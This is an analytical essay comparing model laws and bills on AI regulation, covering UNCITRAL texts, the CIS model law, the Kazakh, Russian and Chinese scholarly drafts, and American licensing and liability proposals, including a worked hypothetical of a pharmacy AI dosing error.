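A buyer and a seller who have made a contract by email usually both want it to be valid, and recognising it in law places little burden on anyone else. UNCITRAL describes its electronic commerce texts as "enabling" rather than regulating. Under safety rules, by contrast, the developer pays for the tests and audits, and most of the people the rules protect will never deal with the developer. The closest parallel in the 1996 text is the risk paragraphs of Article 13, which can leave one party with a loss. Few states enacted them, which is a bad sign for efforts to spread safety duties through model laws.

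Enabling rules also cost little to administer. UNCITRAL notes that joining the 2005 convention has no financial implications and requires neither a dedicated body nor regular reports. Judges apply the rules when a dispute reaches them. A frontier AI law like California's, by contrast, needs an office to receive incident reports and staff who understand them.

States also have different reasons to reject a model law on frontier AI than one on electronic contracts. A government that refuses to recognise electronic contracts mostly harms its own traders, whereas one that declines to regulate frontier developers might attract them while people in other countries bear part of the risk. A common safety rule would therefore be more valuable than a common contract rule, and harder to achieve through voluntary adoption. AI companies share the traders' interest in uniformity, but they may want the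 common duties to be light.

Functional equivalence requires an older rule to adapt. UNCITRAL abandoned the approach in the 2024 text because automation may have no paper counterpart. Drafters of frontier AI laws face a similar difficulty because there is no settled body of law on dangerous models to adapt.

Technology neutrality looks easier to borrow. A drafter might replace a compute threshold, which can become outdated, with a functional requirement that developers use a reliable method of detecting dangerous abilities. Somebody must then decide which methods are reliable. Under the 1996 Model Law, a judge or arbitrator decides after a dispute has arisen, which is tolerable for a lost shipment but too late for a catastrophe. Even in commerce, governments often want to know in advance which methods are reliable. UNCITRAL's texts of 2001 and 2022 allow an authority to approve methods before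 anyone uses them, and ten of ICLRC's 13 jurisdictions have such a system.

Some parts of frontier AI law are closer to commercial law. When one government accepts an incident report made under another's rules, as SB 53 allows California to do with federal rules, the company avoids a second filing. The public loses nothing if the report contains the same information and reaches the people who need it.

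## Model AI laws for the post-Soviet states and for China

UNCITRAL's 2024 text on automated contracting leaves the design and safety of AI systems to other laws. Two model laws propose rules on both for AI in general, not just frontier models. The Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (IPA CIS) adopted its Model Law on Artificial Intelligence Technologies in April 2025 and sent it to parliaments across much of the former Soviet Union. Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published the other in August 2023. They wrote it for China alone, and it had no official standing.

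### Who wrote the CIS model law

In April 2023 the Assembly's secretariat contracted the United Institute of Informatics Problems, part of the National Academy of Sciences of Belarus, to draft the law. Eight of the drafters, who included computer scientists and lawyers, set out a 64-article outline in Ablomeiko, Ablomeiko and colleagues (2024), *Basic Provisions of the Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence"*. Most of the ten tasks they proposed for the law concern growth, such as attracting investment, improving data and training skilled workers, and one is to guarantee that people can use AI systems safely. The drafters cite an online guide to South Korean law in their list of unsolved legal problems, and they took their classification of AI systems from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

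IPA CIS's *Concept of Model Law on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2023) reports that the Assembly's commission on science and education approved the concept in October 2023, with eight parliaments represented. A working group then collected comments from, among others, Russia's digital ministry, experts from Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Russia, and the Russian bank Sberbank, according to IPA CIS's *Work Continues on Draft Model Law on Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024). Tereschenko and Tokolov note that the Russian state had appointed Sberbank to lead AI development, so a company with much at stake could comment on its own future duties.

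The commission approved the finished draft on 6 March 2025. IPA CIS's *Ethical Standards, Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use* (2025) says the law aims to set common terms and principles for using AI, and provides for state support to introduce AI in industry and daily life. The full Assembly adopted the law on 18 April. The work took just under two years, about half the time an American uniform act usually takes.

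IPA CIS's *Heads of CIS Parliaments Adopted Number of Documents at 58th Plenary Session* (2025) announced that the new texts would go to the member parliaments "for implementation in national legislation". Like the Assembly's other model laws, these texts are only recommendations.

### What the draft would regulate

Tereschenko and Tokolov reviewed the draft about two months before the vote, so the adopted wording may differ from the provisions they describe.

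The CIS states shared few definitions, so agreeing on terms was a sensible place to start. Kyrgyz law lists AI among the creative industries, together with programming and robotics. In their 2024 outline, the Belarusian drafters described AI as the ability of a system to perform creative functions that people usually regard as human. They then narrowed the subject to programs that can teach themselves without a human decision-maker, reasoning that existing law can deal with ordinary software. That test is hard to apply to a modern chatbot. Its weights adjust automatically during training, but engineers choose the data and the method, and the weights may stay fixed after release.

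The draft covers AI technologies from the first research to final disposal, except in military systems. Tereschenko and Tokolov think this is probably too wide. The draft names every stage of a system's life but has almost no rules for most of them, and the civil law of the CIS countries already governs research. They point to the EU's AI Act, which places most duties on companies that put a finished system on the market or use one professionally. A law that copied that choice would not cover the period when frontier models are used internally before release.

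Testing and certification are also difficult to cover in a model law, because Russia, Kazakhstan and three other CIS states belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, whose technical regulations bind them. Where the Union has set product requirements, its members cannot follow a voluntary model law instead.

The draft defines five roles. A developer designs an AI system, a producer makes it, an owner has it registered in their name, an operator runs it and a user applies it to a task. The definitions are of limited help because the draft gives its duties to several parties together. One duty is to "create a mechanism for assigning liability", which parliaments would normally expect to find in the law itself.

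Like the EU, the drafters sort AI systems by risk:

- Prohibited systems pose an unacceptable risk or a clear threat to security, and nobody may market them.
- High-risk systems include those for critical infrastructure, biometric identification, education, employment, policing, border control and the courts.
- Medium-risk systems carry special duties of transparency.
- Low-risk systems have no specific requirements.

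The drafters seem to have become less ambitious about liability. The 2024 outline has separate articles on absolute liability, joint liability and compulsory insurance. Absolute liability normally means that a party must pay for harm even if it did nothing wrong. Under joint liability, a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system could claim the full sum from either the hospital or the developer, which would then divide the cost between themselves. Tereschenko and Tokolov discuss neither form of liability in their account of the 2025 draft. They mention liability insurance only as one item on the shared list of duties, and recommend making it compulsory before a system can go on sale.

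They also suggest assigning liability by stage, with a different party liable for development, operation and disposal. This depends on finding the cause of a failure, which they admit is often difficult, and a victim may be unable to tell a design error from misuse. The legal debate continued after the vote. *Trends in the Development of Tort Law and CIS Model Legislation on Artificial Intelligence* (Bogustov, 2026) centres on whether harm by AI needs fundamentally new forms of liability.

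### The largest models

Neither the 2024 outline nor the review of the 2025 draft mentions a compute threshold or any special duties for developers of the largest models. A company that trained such a model would have the general duties of a developer, such as managing risk at each stage and keeping the system transparent and traceable. The draft also provides for regular quality assessments during development, production and operation to check the system's accuracy, reliability and suitability for its intended purpose.

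Such an assessment works best for a system with one purpose. An examiner can check an X-ray tool's readings against radiologists' diagnoses, but a general-purpose model can write software, mark essays and answer questions about viruses. The risk groups also suit single-purpose systems better, because most of them depend on where people use the system. A frontier model might be high-risk in a court and low-risk in a video game, but the dangers that concern California's legislators, such as expert help with a biological weapon, come from the model's abilities. An official might still place such a model in the prohibited group as a "clear" security threat, but the law would provide no method for deciding this.

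The Assembly's earlier Model Law on Digital Health Care, from 2023, contains a more practical safety rule for a narrower field. It requires a public body to monitor AI systems by recording their undesired responses and any facts that put patients or medical workers at risk. This is close to an incident-reporting system, and a drafter could extend it to frontier models more easily than the general duties in the AI draft.

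### Kazakhstan's and Russia's laws

Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025, seven months after the Assembly's vote. The law, *On Artificial Intelligence* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025), defines AI as an ability to imitate human cognitive functions with results that match or surpass those of human intellectual activity. It also defines a "data library" (a body of data suitable for training models) and the person who produces one. Usmanova (2025) reports in *Kazakhstan establishes national platform under new AI legislation* that the law holds owners, operators and users accountable according to their roles.

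Khamidullina, writing for the legal directory Chambers, objects that the Kazakh law does not define "developer", "distributor" or "integrator" (a company that builds a model into its own product). If a local firm builds a service on a model from OpenAI and the service causes harm, a court may struggle to decide whether the firm or OpenAI is responsible.

Russia's law, signed in July 2026, is narrower and deals with foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), the law defines a foundation model as a program that performs a large number of intellectual tasks at a human level and has at least one billion parameters (roughly, the model's weights).

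A billion is a low figure. If a developer trained a model with a billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, which was Caputo's estimate for leading models in early 2025, the total would be

6 × 10⁹ weights × (1.5 × 10¹³ tokens) = 9 × 10²² FLOP.

This is less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold and less than a thousandth of California's. The requirement of human-level performance will exclude some small models, but it is vague, so the Russian definition could cover many models far from the frontier.

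Russia's AI law mainly regulates who controls a model. According to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026), a model counts as "sovereign" only if a Russian company develops it, controls it throughout its life and hosts it in Russian data centres. A "national" model also needs a Russian developer but may contain foreign open-source components. Both kinds must comply with Russia's "traditional moral and spiritual values". In exchange, developers get access to state data for training, and the government may require state bodies and other sensitive sectors to use only these models.

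Most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on sovereign and national models, developers' obligations and labels for AI-generated sound and images take effect in March 2027. Existing systems that keep their data in Russia are exempt until September 2032. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, adds that developers may train on copyrighted works to which they have lawful access. Neither agency describes a duty to test for catastrophic risks or to report serious incidents.

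The table compares the national laws with the CIS draft as Tereschenko and Tokolov describe it. The entry on Kazakh local systems comes from a clause in Republic of Kazakhstan (2025).

| Subject | CIS draft, early 2025 | Kazakhstan, 2025 | Russia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI technologies, except military ones | AI systems in general | Foundation models with at least a billion parameters |
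| Classification | Four risk groups, one of them prohibited | Three risk levels | Sovereign and national models |
| Main parties | Owner, developer, producer, operator, user | Owner, operator, user | Developer, service provider |
| Local control | No rule described | Offline systems for restricted data | Government may require Russian models in sensitive sectors |

### Borrowing or resemblance

The Kazakh law and the CIS draft both cover AI broadly and rank it by risk, and Kazakh parliamentarians and experts took part in work on the model law. The Assembly could claim this as a success, but most of the similarities have simpler explanations than the model law's influence.

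The definition of AI includes a phrase about results that match or surpass human intellectual activity. Russia's national AI strategy, first approved in 2019, used that phrase well before the Assembly hired its drafters. Uzbekistan used a similar phrase in its own strategy in October 2024. The Kazakh wording was already in the Mazhilis bill *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the lower house of Kazakhstan's parliament published that September. Kazakh officials could have taken the phrase from Moscow, the model law or general use among Russian-speaking lawyers, and the wording alone is not enough to tell which.

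The risk levels probably come from the EU. Legal 500's *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"* states that the Kazakh draft was partly based on the EU's AI Act. The list of high-risk uses in the CIS draft also closely follows the EU's. If both sets of drafters copied from the EU, their texts would resemble each other even if neither had read the other's work.

The timing does not show whether the model law influenced Kazakhstan's bill either. Kazakhstan's AI drafts were before its parliament in early 2025, according to Chambers' *Overview of Kazakhstani Draft Laws on AI*, so work on them began before the model law was finished. The bill remained under consideration for several months after the Assembly's vote, and a committee could have added something from the model law. Kazakh experts could equally have brought ideas from their own bill into the model law.

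The CIS draft defines an AI developer, and Khamidullina complains that the Kazakh law does not. This difference counts against close copying, because anyone working clause by clause from the model would have seen the definition.

Russia's 2026 law has a different subject from the CIS model, and its leading ideas have Russian sources. WAM lists respect for a person's free will among the law's principles. Russia's voluntary code of conduct for AI already contained that principle, and President Putin had called for self-sufficiency in AI in a February 2024 speech. Other Russian proposals are closer to the CIS model. MV Legal's *Russia Unveils New AI Bill* describes a broader bill, then open for public comment, with rules on liability and a planned start in September 2027.

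A Russian bill analysed by KKMP Legal gives separate duties to the model's developer, the system's operator, the service's owner and the user. A firm that adds its own interface to another company's model is an operator, and it is also a service owner if it opens the result to outside users. This division of duties would address Tereschenko and Tokolov's complaint about the CIS draft. It would not be evidence of the Assembly's influence, because the bill improves on the Assembly's text by departing from it.

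Better evidence that a national law drew on the model law would be a ministry's explanatory note crediting the model, or an unusual clause that appears in both laws and nowhere earlier. A parliament could also publish a table matching its law's articles to the model's, much as the matrix for UN Security Council Resolution 1540 matches national laws to the resolution's requirements.

### The Assembly's concern about implementation

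By April 2025 the Assembly had adopted 714 model laws and other documents, but this total does not show how many parliaments have used them. At a round table in St Petersburg in June 2026, Andrey Klishas, who chairs the constitutional committee of Russia's upper house, stressed the importance of assessing how national legal systems implement model laws. Igor Petrishenko, a senior CIS official, called for effective mechanisms to carry out decisions made within the CIS. IPA CIS (2026) reports both remarks but gives no rate of adoption.

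The same worry exists in the parliamentary assembly of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance with several of the same members. The assembly adopted 35 model laws and recommendations in five years and now plans its own model law on AI. Igor Sergeyenko, the speaker of Belarus's lower house, said in December 2025 that all such texts should be written into national legislation, according to BelTA's *Sergeyenko* (2025). A second AI text could make this harder, because a country that belongs to both bodies may soon have two model laws on the same subject that define terms differently.

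In May 2026 the Assembly approved IPA CIS's *Regulation on the Drafting of Model Legislative Acts and Recommendations* (2026), which covers when the Assembly accepts a project, how the work proceeds and what form the finished document takes. Better drafting would help with the faults that Tereschenko and Tokolov found, such as duties assigned to no one in particular, but it would help less when a parliament has no time for the bill or prefers its own. The OPCW has found the same limit with its kit, even though states have a treaty obligation to legislate.

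### The Chinese scholars' negative list

The Chinese text has strict rules on most of the questions that the CIS draft left open. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), an unofficial translation, has 73 articles. The scholars later revised the draft. Version 1.0 would create a National AI Office with branches of government below it, and would apply to foreign companies whose AI affects China's security or the interests of its people.

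The model law centres on a Negative List, a register of AI products and services that nobody may develop or provide without a permit. Developers must get the permit before they begin research. For everything else, a provider only has to file some information, including its own safety assessment, within ten working days after starting the service. The authority checks that the documents are complete and issues a number.

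The model law leaves it to the AI authority to write and revise the list. The authority must consider how important a technology is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, tampered with or illegally obtained it. It must publish the first list at least six months before the law takes effect. A legislature that passed the text would therefore approve a strict permit system without knowing which companies would need permits.

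An applicant must be a legal entity established in China, and the person in charge must be a Chinese citizen. The company needs qualified staff, suitable premises, funding, an emergency plan, and systems for managing quality and data security. The authority has ten working days to do a first check of the documents. It then has 45 days to decide, with a possible extension of ten more, and must give reasons if it refuses. It can suspend a permit after a major security incident and revoke it if the company fails to correct the problem.

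Each permit specifies a period and a scope. A company has to apply again if technical improvements or new uses change the risks, so a frontier developer might have to do so for every substantial upgrade. The scholars also require a security assessment with the first application, but if the model does not exist yet, the assessment can describe only the plan and the precautions. An American advocacy group's model bill, which would license frontier development, has the same problem.

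The citizenship rule also shows how a clause can suit one country but work badly as a template for many. If ten states copied it, each requiring its own nationality, a developer operating in all ten would need ten subsidiaries, each with a different person in charge. The market would be more divided than before, even though the permits had a common form.

### Duties for foundation models and the penalties

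Developers of foundation models have extra duties even if their models are not on the Negative List. They must set up systems to manage security risks, the model and its data. They must write fair rules for the companies that build on the model and must not abuse a dominant market position. If one of those companies seriously breaks the law, the developer must act against it, such as by cutting off its access.

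The most unusual duty requires each foundation-model developer to establish an independent body, composed mainly of outsiders, to supervise its work. Each developer must also publish a social responsibility report every year. California's SB 53, by contrast, relies on developers to write their own safety frameworks and report to officials. An outside body could see problems before anyone files a report if it has access to internal documents and members who can understand them, but the scholars specify neither. They also leave "foundation model" out of their four definitions, so a university laboratory with a small model might need the same supervisory body as the largest companies.

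When a security incident occurs, a provider must act at once, inform users "in a timely manner" and tell the authorities what happened. There is no deadline in hours or days. If the fault began in development, the developer must warn other providers and suspend the product until the problem is resolved. Every provider must also carry out an audit at least every two years.

Serious violations carry fines of up to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue, and the managers responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan. A company that operates without a permit also risks a fine of 4% of its revenue. But the article that sets this fine refers to Article 32, which lets members of the public ask the authority questions, instead of Article 24, which bans operating without a permit. This is presumably a numbering mistake, but a legislature that adopted the text unchanged could have a fine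 that isn't clearly tied to an offence.

In civil claims under the scholars' text, a developer or provider that breaches its duties and causes harm must pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault. This is milder than the absolute liability in the Belarusian outline, but the victim still does not have to explain what went wrong inside a model. The text also has lenient provisions. The authority would list minor violations that carry no penalty, run a testing scheme with reduced liability for participating companies, and let prosecutors drop cases against companies that reform their compliance systems.

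China has so far preferred narrower rules. Its interim measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, the same month the scholars published version 1.0, and its rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. The government put a general AI law on its legislative plan for 2023, but by 2025 the plan no longer listed one. The labelling rules resemble a clause in the model law, but this is weak evidence of influence, because the clause requires providers to mark synthetic content "in accordance with the relevant national regulations" and so builds on rules the state had already made.

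### Official and scholarly authorship

Official backing helped the CIS text reach legislators. Delegates from eight countries discussed it, ministries could object to it in advance, and the Assembly promised to send it to every member parliament. But needing approval from so many people also tends to produce wording that nobody objects to. Under one clause, for example, researchers, producers and funders are all to ensure "maximum security", which is acceptable to every government but too vague for prosecutors to enforce easily.

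The Chinese scholars had no such route, but they could name a regulator, set deadlines in days and set the amounts of fines, partly because they were writing for one country. The CIS drafters could not choose a single regulator for Armenia, Russia and Uzbekistan, and a fine large enough to worry a company in Moscow might put one in Bishkek out of business. But they could have stated which party bears each duty, since that does not depend on a country's institutions.

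In *Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies" Adopted by the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly* (2025), UIIP NAS of Belarus, the institute that drafted the CIS law, called its adoption proof of the country's "high expert role". A ministry that has to write a bill may find the unofficial Chinese text more useful than the CIS law, because it contains a working procedure for permits, with the steps in order. The ministry would have to correct the reference to Article 32, decide which models count as foundation models and write the Negative List itself.

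## Model bills from American advocacy groups

American advocacy groups have written model bills that differ widely on who should oversee frontier AI. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress from 2023 to 2025, drafted a federal licensing system similar to the Chinese scholars' permits. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, would rely on the courts, and its two bills of July 2026 would make it easier to sue developers. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators and companies, is more worried about bad regulation and wants states to identify the rules that obstruct AI before they add new ones.

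### A federal regulator

The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in April of that year. The bill would create a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, under a head whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. A blogger, thezvi, in *RTFB*, worked through the text section by section. It sorts AI systems into tiers:

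- **Low concern.** The system used less than 10²⁴ FLOP in its final training run. The developer has no duties.
- **Medium concern.** The system used at least 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer registers a training plan in advance and tests the system every month. If it scores 80% on any of the benchmarks that the bill specifies, training must stop, because the system now belongs in the next tier.
- **High concern.** The system has an ability that could pose a major security risk, or is at or near the frontier. The developer needs permits.
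- **Extremely high concern.** The agency would have 12 months to define this tier and 30 months to write the conditions for deployment. It would consider, for instance, whether anyone had proved mathematically that the system was safe.

The threshold between low and medium concern, 10²⁴ FLOP, is fairly low. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, Caputo's figure for early 2025, would reach it with about 11 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of a frontier model. thezvi, who supports regulation of this kind, thought the threshold too low.

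A high-concern system needs separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment. Each permit is specific, so a developer must apply again if it wants to add a feature missing from its training permit or if it substantially changes its user base. Narrow tools such as weather forecasting and fraud detection qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages.

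The agency picks three officials at random, whom the bill calls "AI Judges", to evaluate an application within 60 days. They score it against a list of criteria. For a training permit, these include the applicant's forecast of the model's capabilities and a plan for halting if the model turns out differently. For deployment, the applicant needs evidence that the model behaves safely under plausible conditions, plus a way to shut it down. The judges can also require insurance or outside audits. A company that loses can appeal to a board and then to court.

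The bill gives no passing score, so a developer could spend heavily on preparations without knowing what would satisfy the panel. Applicants also earn credit for their reputation, which thezvi feared would favour established companies or let an administration punish its critics. But he worried that the appeals process was too lenient, because only the applicant gets another chance. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because the worst mistake is to convict an innocent person, whereas the worst mistake under this bill is to approve a dangerous model.

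Models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, fit the criteria badly because their developers can't monitor them, shut them down or stop users from removing the safeguards. The bill requires the judges to weigh the benefits of open development and forbids automatic refusal, but thezvi concluded that no high-concern model with open weights could do well under the criteria as written.

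Someone who trains a model after the agency has refused a permit, or who ignores an emergency order, faces 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit is only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year, so, as thezvi noticed, a developer that expects a refusal might be safer not applying.

In an emergency, the President could suspend permits, seize model weights or order a general halt to AI activity for up to a year, or longer only if Congress agreed. Critics thought these powers were too broad. The argument for them is that a president who believed an AI system was about to cause a catastrophe would act even without a statute defining these powers, and with less restraint.

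### What the revision changed

Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, describes the April 2025 version as more "Republican-friendly", with more work for private auditors and less for officials. Center for AI Policy (2025) requires an independent auditor to certify that a frontier system has adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A smaller federal office reviews the audit and can demand more safeguards before it issues a deployment permit.

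Some developers already hire outside evaluators, but Green-Lowe argues that these evaluators have little bargaining power. Companies often give them a prototype instead of the final model, or too little time. If the law required an audit and officials could block a release, an evaluator could insist on proper access. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do with accountants, an auditor who refuses to certify a model may lose the next contract. The federal office therefore needs enough experts of its own to recognise a weak audit, which is why the bill includes special hiring powers.

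The revision also exempts developers of narrow AI and any developer that spends less than $1 billion on training. This addresses the complaint about small models, but a fixed sum buys more computation as chips improve, so the exemption would gradually cover stronger models unless someone lowered the threshold.

The hardware rules now set security standards for the largest data centres, require those centres to know who their customers are, and require reports from wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter. Green-Lowe says the government has no list of the country's data centres, so it could not stop frontier development quickly even if it decided to. The Center wanted the government to be able to order a pause, though it did not advocate one.

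The 2024 version had broad liability rules, including strict liability with an exception for good-faith errors. The revision lets private groups sue if they suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage, and lets the federal government sue on the public's behalf when a model creates a major security risk. It keeps the emergency powers, with set procedures and compensation for innocent parties.

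### Too detailed or too open-ended

One critic of the 2025 bill objected that it read like an agency's regulation because it puts figures such as 10²⁶ FLOP in its definitions. Congress rarely revisits a law, so statutes normally state a broad purpose and leave technical figures to officials. In a few years every new model might exceed that number, including harmless ones. Better algorithms might also let a developer build a dangerous model with too little computation for the law to cover.

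The Center replied that the regulator could change the figures. The rulemaking section gives the administrator "full power" to issue rules and expressly allows changes to technical thresholds, such as the definition of a high-performance AI chip. It lists improvements in algorithms as a reason for changing them. This fully answers the objection to the thresholds. The reply is weaker on the critic's doubt that the methods of governance would last, because the administrator can change thresholds but cannot replace audits and permits with something else.

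Opponents of the 2024 version complained that it delegated too much. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of technology, called it the "most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read. His best example was a clause on rules that Congress rejects. Under existing law, an agency may not reissue a rejected rule in substantially the same form. Under the bill, changing one important threshold by at least 20% makes a rule different enough. If Congress had struck down a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the agency could have reissued the rule with a threshold of 1.2 × 10²⁴, which would exempt hardly anyone. thezvi, who defended most of the bill, wanted this clause removed.

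Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, called the permits an unconstitutional "prior restraint", the legal term for official approval of speech before publication. His objection depends on whether training or releasing a model counts as speech. At thezvi's request, someone with experience of political campaigns read the text. This reader thought it was professionally drafted but would have given the work to an existing agency, because a new one must hire staff, set up offices and learn to enforce rules all at once.

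### Two liability bills

Liability needs no new agency, and it leaves developers to work out how to prevent harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* argues that developers are in the best position to make a model safe because they know the most about its design, training data and test results. According to the bill's findings, developers currently use contracts to pass liability to business customers who have little ability to test the model.

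American product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, but courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The bill would settle this for frontier models. It names the developer as the manufacturer, unless the developer proves that someone else altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count as an unforeseeable alteration.

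The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* covers only the worst accidents and imposes strict liability, so the developer pays even if it was careful. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The bill classifies frontier development as one of these activities, on the grounds that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk and that a few companies take the profits.

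Harm is catastrophic if it includes 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries can add up over twelve months and across all of one developer's models, so a hundred separate fatal errors in a year would count as catastrophic.

Under the catastrophe bill, a frontier developer must both have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run and control a frontier model. Under the product liability bill, either condition is enough. That bill defines a frontier model as one that can perform tasks in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and could cause death or serious injury without meaningful human control. A small company with a capable model could therefore be covered even if it used far less compute than the threshold.

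### One accident under three rules

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to prepare prescriptions. A small software firm built the agent on a frontier model, which a large developer trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The agent confuses two tablet strengths and doubles the dose of a blood thinner for 620 patients. All of them suffer serious bleeding, and 14 die. A survivor sues the model's developer.

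In an ordinary negligence case, she must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to act as a reasonable developer would, and that the failure caused her injury. The second point is the hardest to prove because the developer holds the evidence about testing. The developer will also blame the pharmacy for sending out the tablets without a pharmacist's check. She might do better to sue the pharmacy, because a jury can easily understand its mistake.

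Under the product liability bill, she must prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The court considers whether a pharmacist could realistically have stopped the agent in time, whether the developer tested the model properly, and whether it warned customers about such errors. The developer can't defend itself by saying the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. It must keep test results and logs for at least six years, and if it doesn't produce them, the court may assume they would have hurt its case.

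She can also sue the software firm and the pharmacy under the bill. The three are jointly and severally liable, so she could normally collect the full sum from any one of them. But the clause makes them liable "to the extent" that each one's conduct was a proximate (legally sufficient) cause of the harm. A defendant could argue that this wording limits its liability to its own share, and a state adopting the bill should decide which meaning it wants. If the pharmacy had agreed by contract to cover the developer's losses, the bill would cancel that promise.

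Much of this inquiry resembles a negligence case, since the court still asks whether testing and safeguards were reasonable. The patient mainly benefits from the records, the wider choice of defendants and no longer having to argue over whether software is a product.

Under the catastrophe bill, she doesn't have to show a defect or carelessness, only that the model caused her injury and that the total harm was large enough. The 620 serious injuries meet that threshold. If there had been 480, she would have no claim under this bill, even though her own injury would be the same. Proving the total could be expensive because she needs evidence about hundreds of strangers, but the bill lets victims sue as a class. She can't use it against the pharmacy or the software firm, as long as neither is under common control with the developer.

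| | Negligence | Product liability bill | Catastrophe bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must she prove carelessness? | Yes | No, but testing and safeguards count | No |
| Must she prove a defect? | No | Yes | No |
| Must she prove causation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the number of victims matter? | No | No | Yes, at least 500 injured here |
| Whom can she sue? | Anyone who was careless | Developer, software firm, pharmacy | Developer only |

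Every rule still requires proof of causation, which would be harder to establish if a terrorist had used the model to make a weapon, because the developer would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. The catastrophe bill partly addresses this for models with open weights by making their developers liable for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any use within five years of release. For other models, a court would have to apply its usual rules on whether a criminal's act relieves the developer of responsibility.

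Liability is also limited by what a developer can pay. Beyond that point, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. The Center's 2024 bill let officials require insurance, but neither of the Future of Life Institute's bills does. Because liability depends on survivors and working courts, it is also a poor remedy for the extreme scenarios that worry the Institute most. Green-Lowe treats liability as a complement to permits. Officials will never know everything a company knows, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to act on its private information even after it has a permit.

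Both bills could have effects far outside the state that enacts them. They apply if someone suffers harm in the state or if the developer makes the model available there. If Vermont passed the catastrophe bill, patients in Ohio could argue that it covered them because the developer had customers in Vermont. Courts might well refuse to let one state's law reach so far. If they allowed it, the Institute would need to persuade only one legislature, rather than the many that most model laws need.

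The catastrophe bill also has drafting problems. It defines a "frontier AI model", but its clauses on open weights and exemptions refer to a "high-capability AI model", which it never defines. The numbering of the definitions jumps from 3 to 5, so the missing definition may have been deleted. The bill lets the state's attorney general seek up to $5 million "per violation", with no cap for critical infrastructure. But its main section makes developers liable for harm without prohibiting any conduct, so a court would have to decide what counts as a violation.

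### ALEC's office for removing barriers

ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* starts from the view that governments have often reacted to new technology in a "panicked and misguided" way. It argues for caution because AI has no agreed definition, so a general AI law may cover a great deal of ordinary software. Any definition is also likely to go out of date because the technology changes quickly. The act adds that specialised regulators can protect consumers, but the industries they oversee may come to control them.

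These are serious points, and the Russian and CIS drafters' trouble with definitions supports some of them. ALEC proposes regulating particular uses of AI under existing laws. A bank that discriminates in lending breaks the law whether a clerk or a computer made the decision, and the act supports enforcing that law. The act opposes banning AI or greatly restricting its use.

The act would set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy under the state's attorney general. The office would review the state's existing AI rules to see whether each achieves its purpose without impeding development, and would look for gaps in the law. State agencies could, but would not have to, compile inventories of the AI they use, with details such as cost, data sources and any bias found in testing.

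Its main tool is a "Learning Laboratory", in which companies work with officials on questions that the office selects. Participants can apply for "regulatory mitigation", which may mean lower fines, time to correct a violation before penalties begin, or special terms on when they must compensate users. For example, the office might let a start-up with an AI tool for reading skin photographs serve 2,000 patients in one county, subject to reduced fines, and use the results to judge whether the state should keep its rule.

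The company has to show that it has the expertise and money to run the trial, that the possible benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, and that it has a plan to monitor those risks. It must report any harm to consumers immediately. All laws that the agreement does not waive still apply, and the office can remove a participant at any time for any reason. An agreement lasts at most 12 months and can be extended once for the same length.

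This is a reasonable way to learn about a skin-photograph tool, because the trial is small and the mistakes are visible, but it is less suited to frontier models. The office may recommend new rules only for harm that is "substantial, non-speculative, concrete, and redressable". An AI-assisted epidemic has not happened, so an official could call it speculative, and no court could redress most of the damage. ALEC would presumably see this as a strength, since the test stops states from regulating on the basis of fears. Supporters of the other bills would reply that a state cannot wait for a catastrophe to happen before making rules to prevent one.

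The act also has practical faults. It does not define AI, consistent with ALEC's doubts about defining it, so the office must decide which technology and which rules its reviews cover. The act also expires one year after enactment unless the legislature renews it for another year. Because the office must first appoint staff and write its rules, a 12-month agreement would almost certainly outlast the act, which might make a company hesitate to invest.

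### What became of the bills

The Center for AI Policy released its *Model Legislation* (2024) in April 2024 without a congressional sponsor and invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of it. A year later, in *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center acknowledged that the revised bill was ambitious compared with anything under discussion in Congress and offered to help offices split off small portions.

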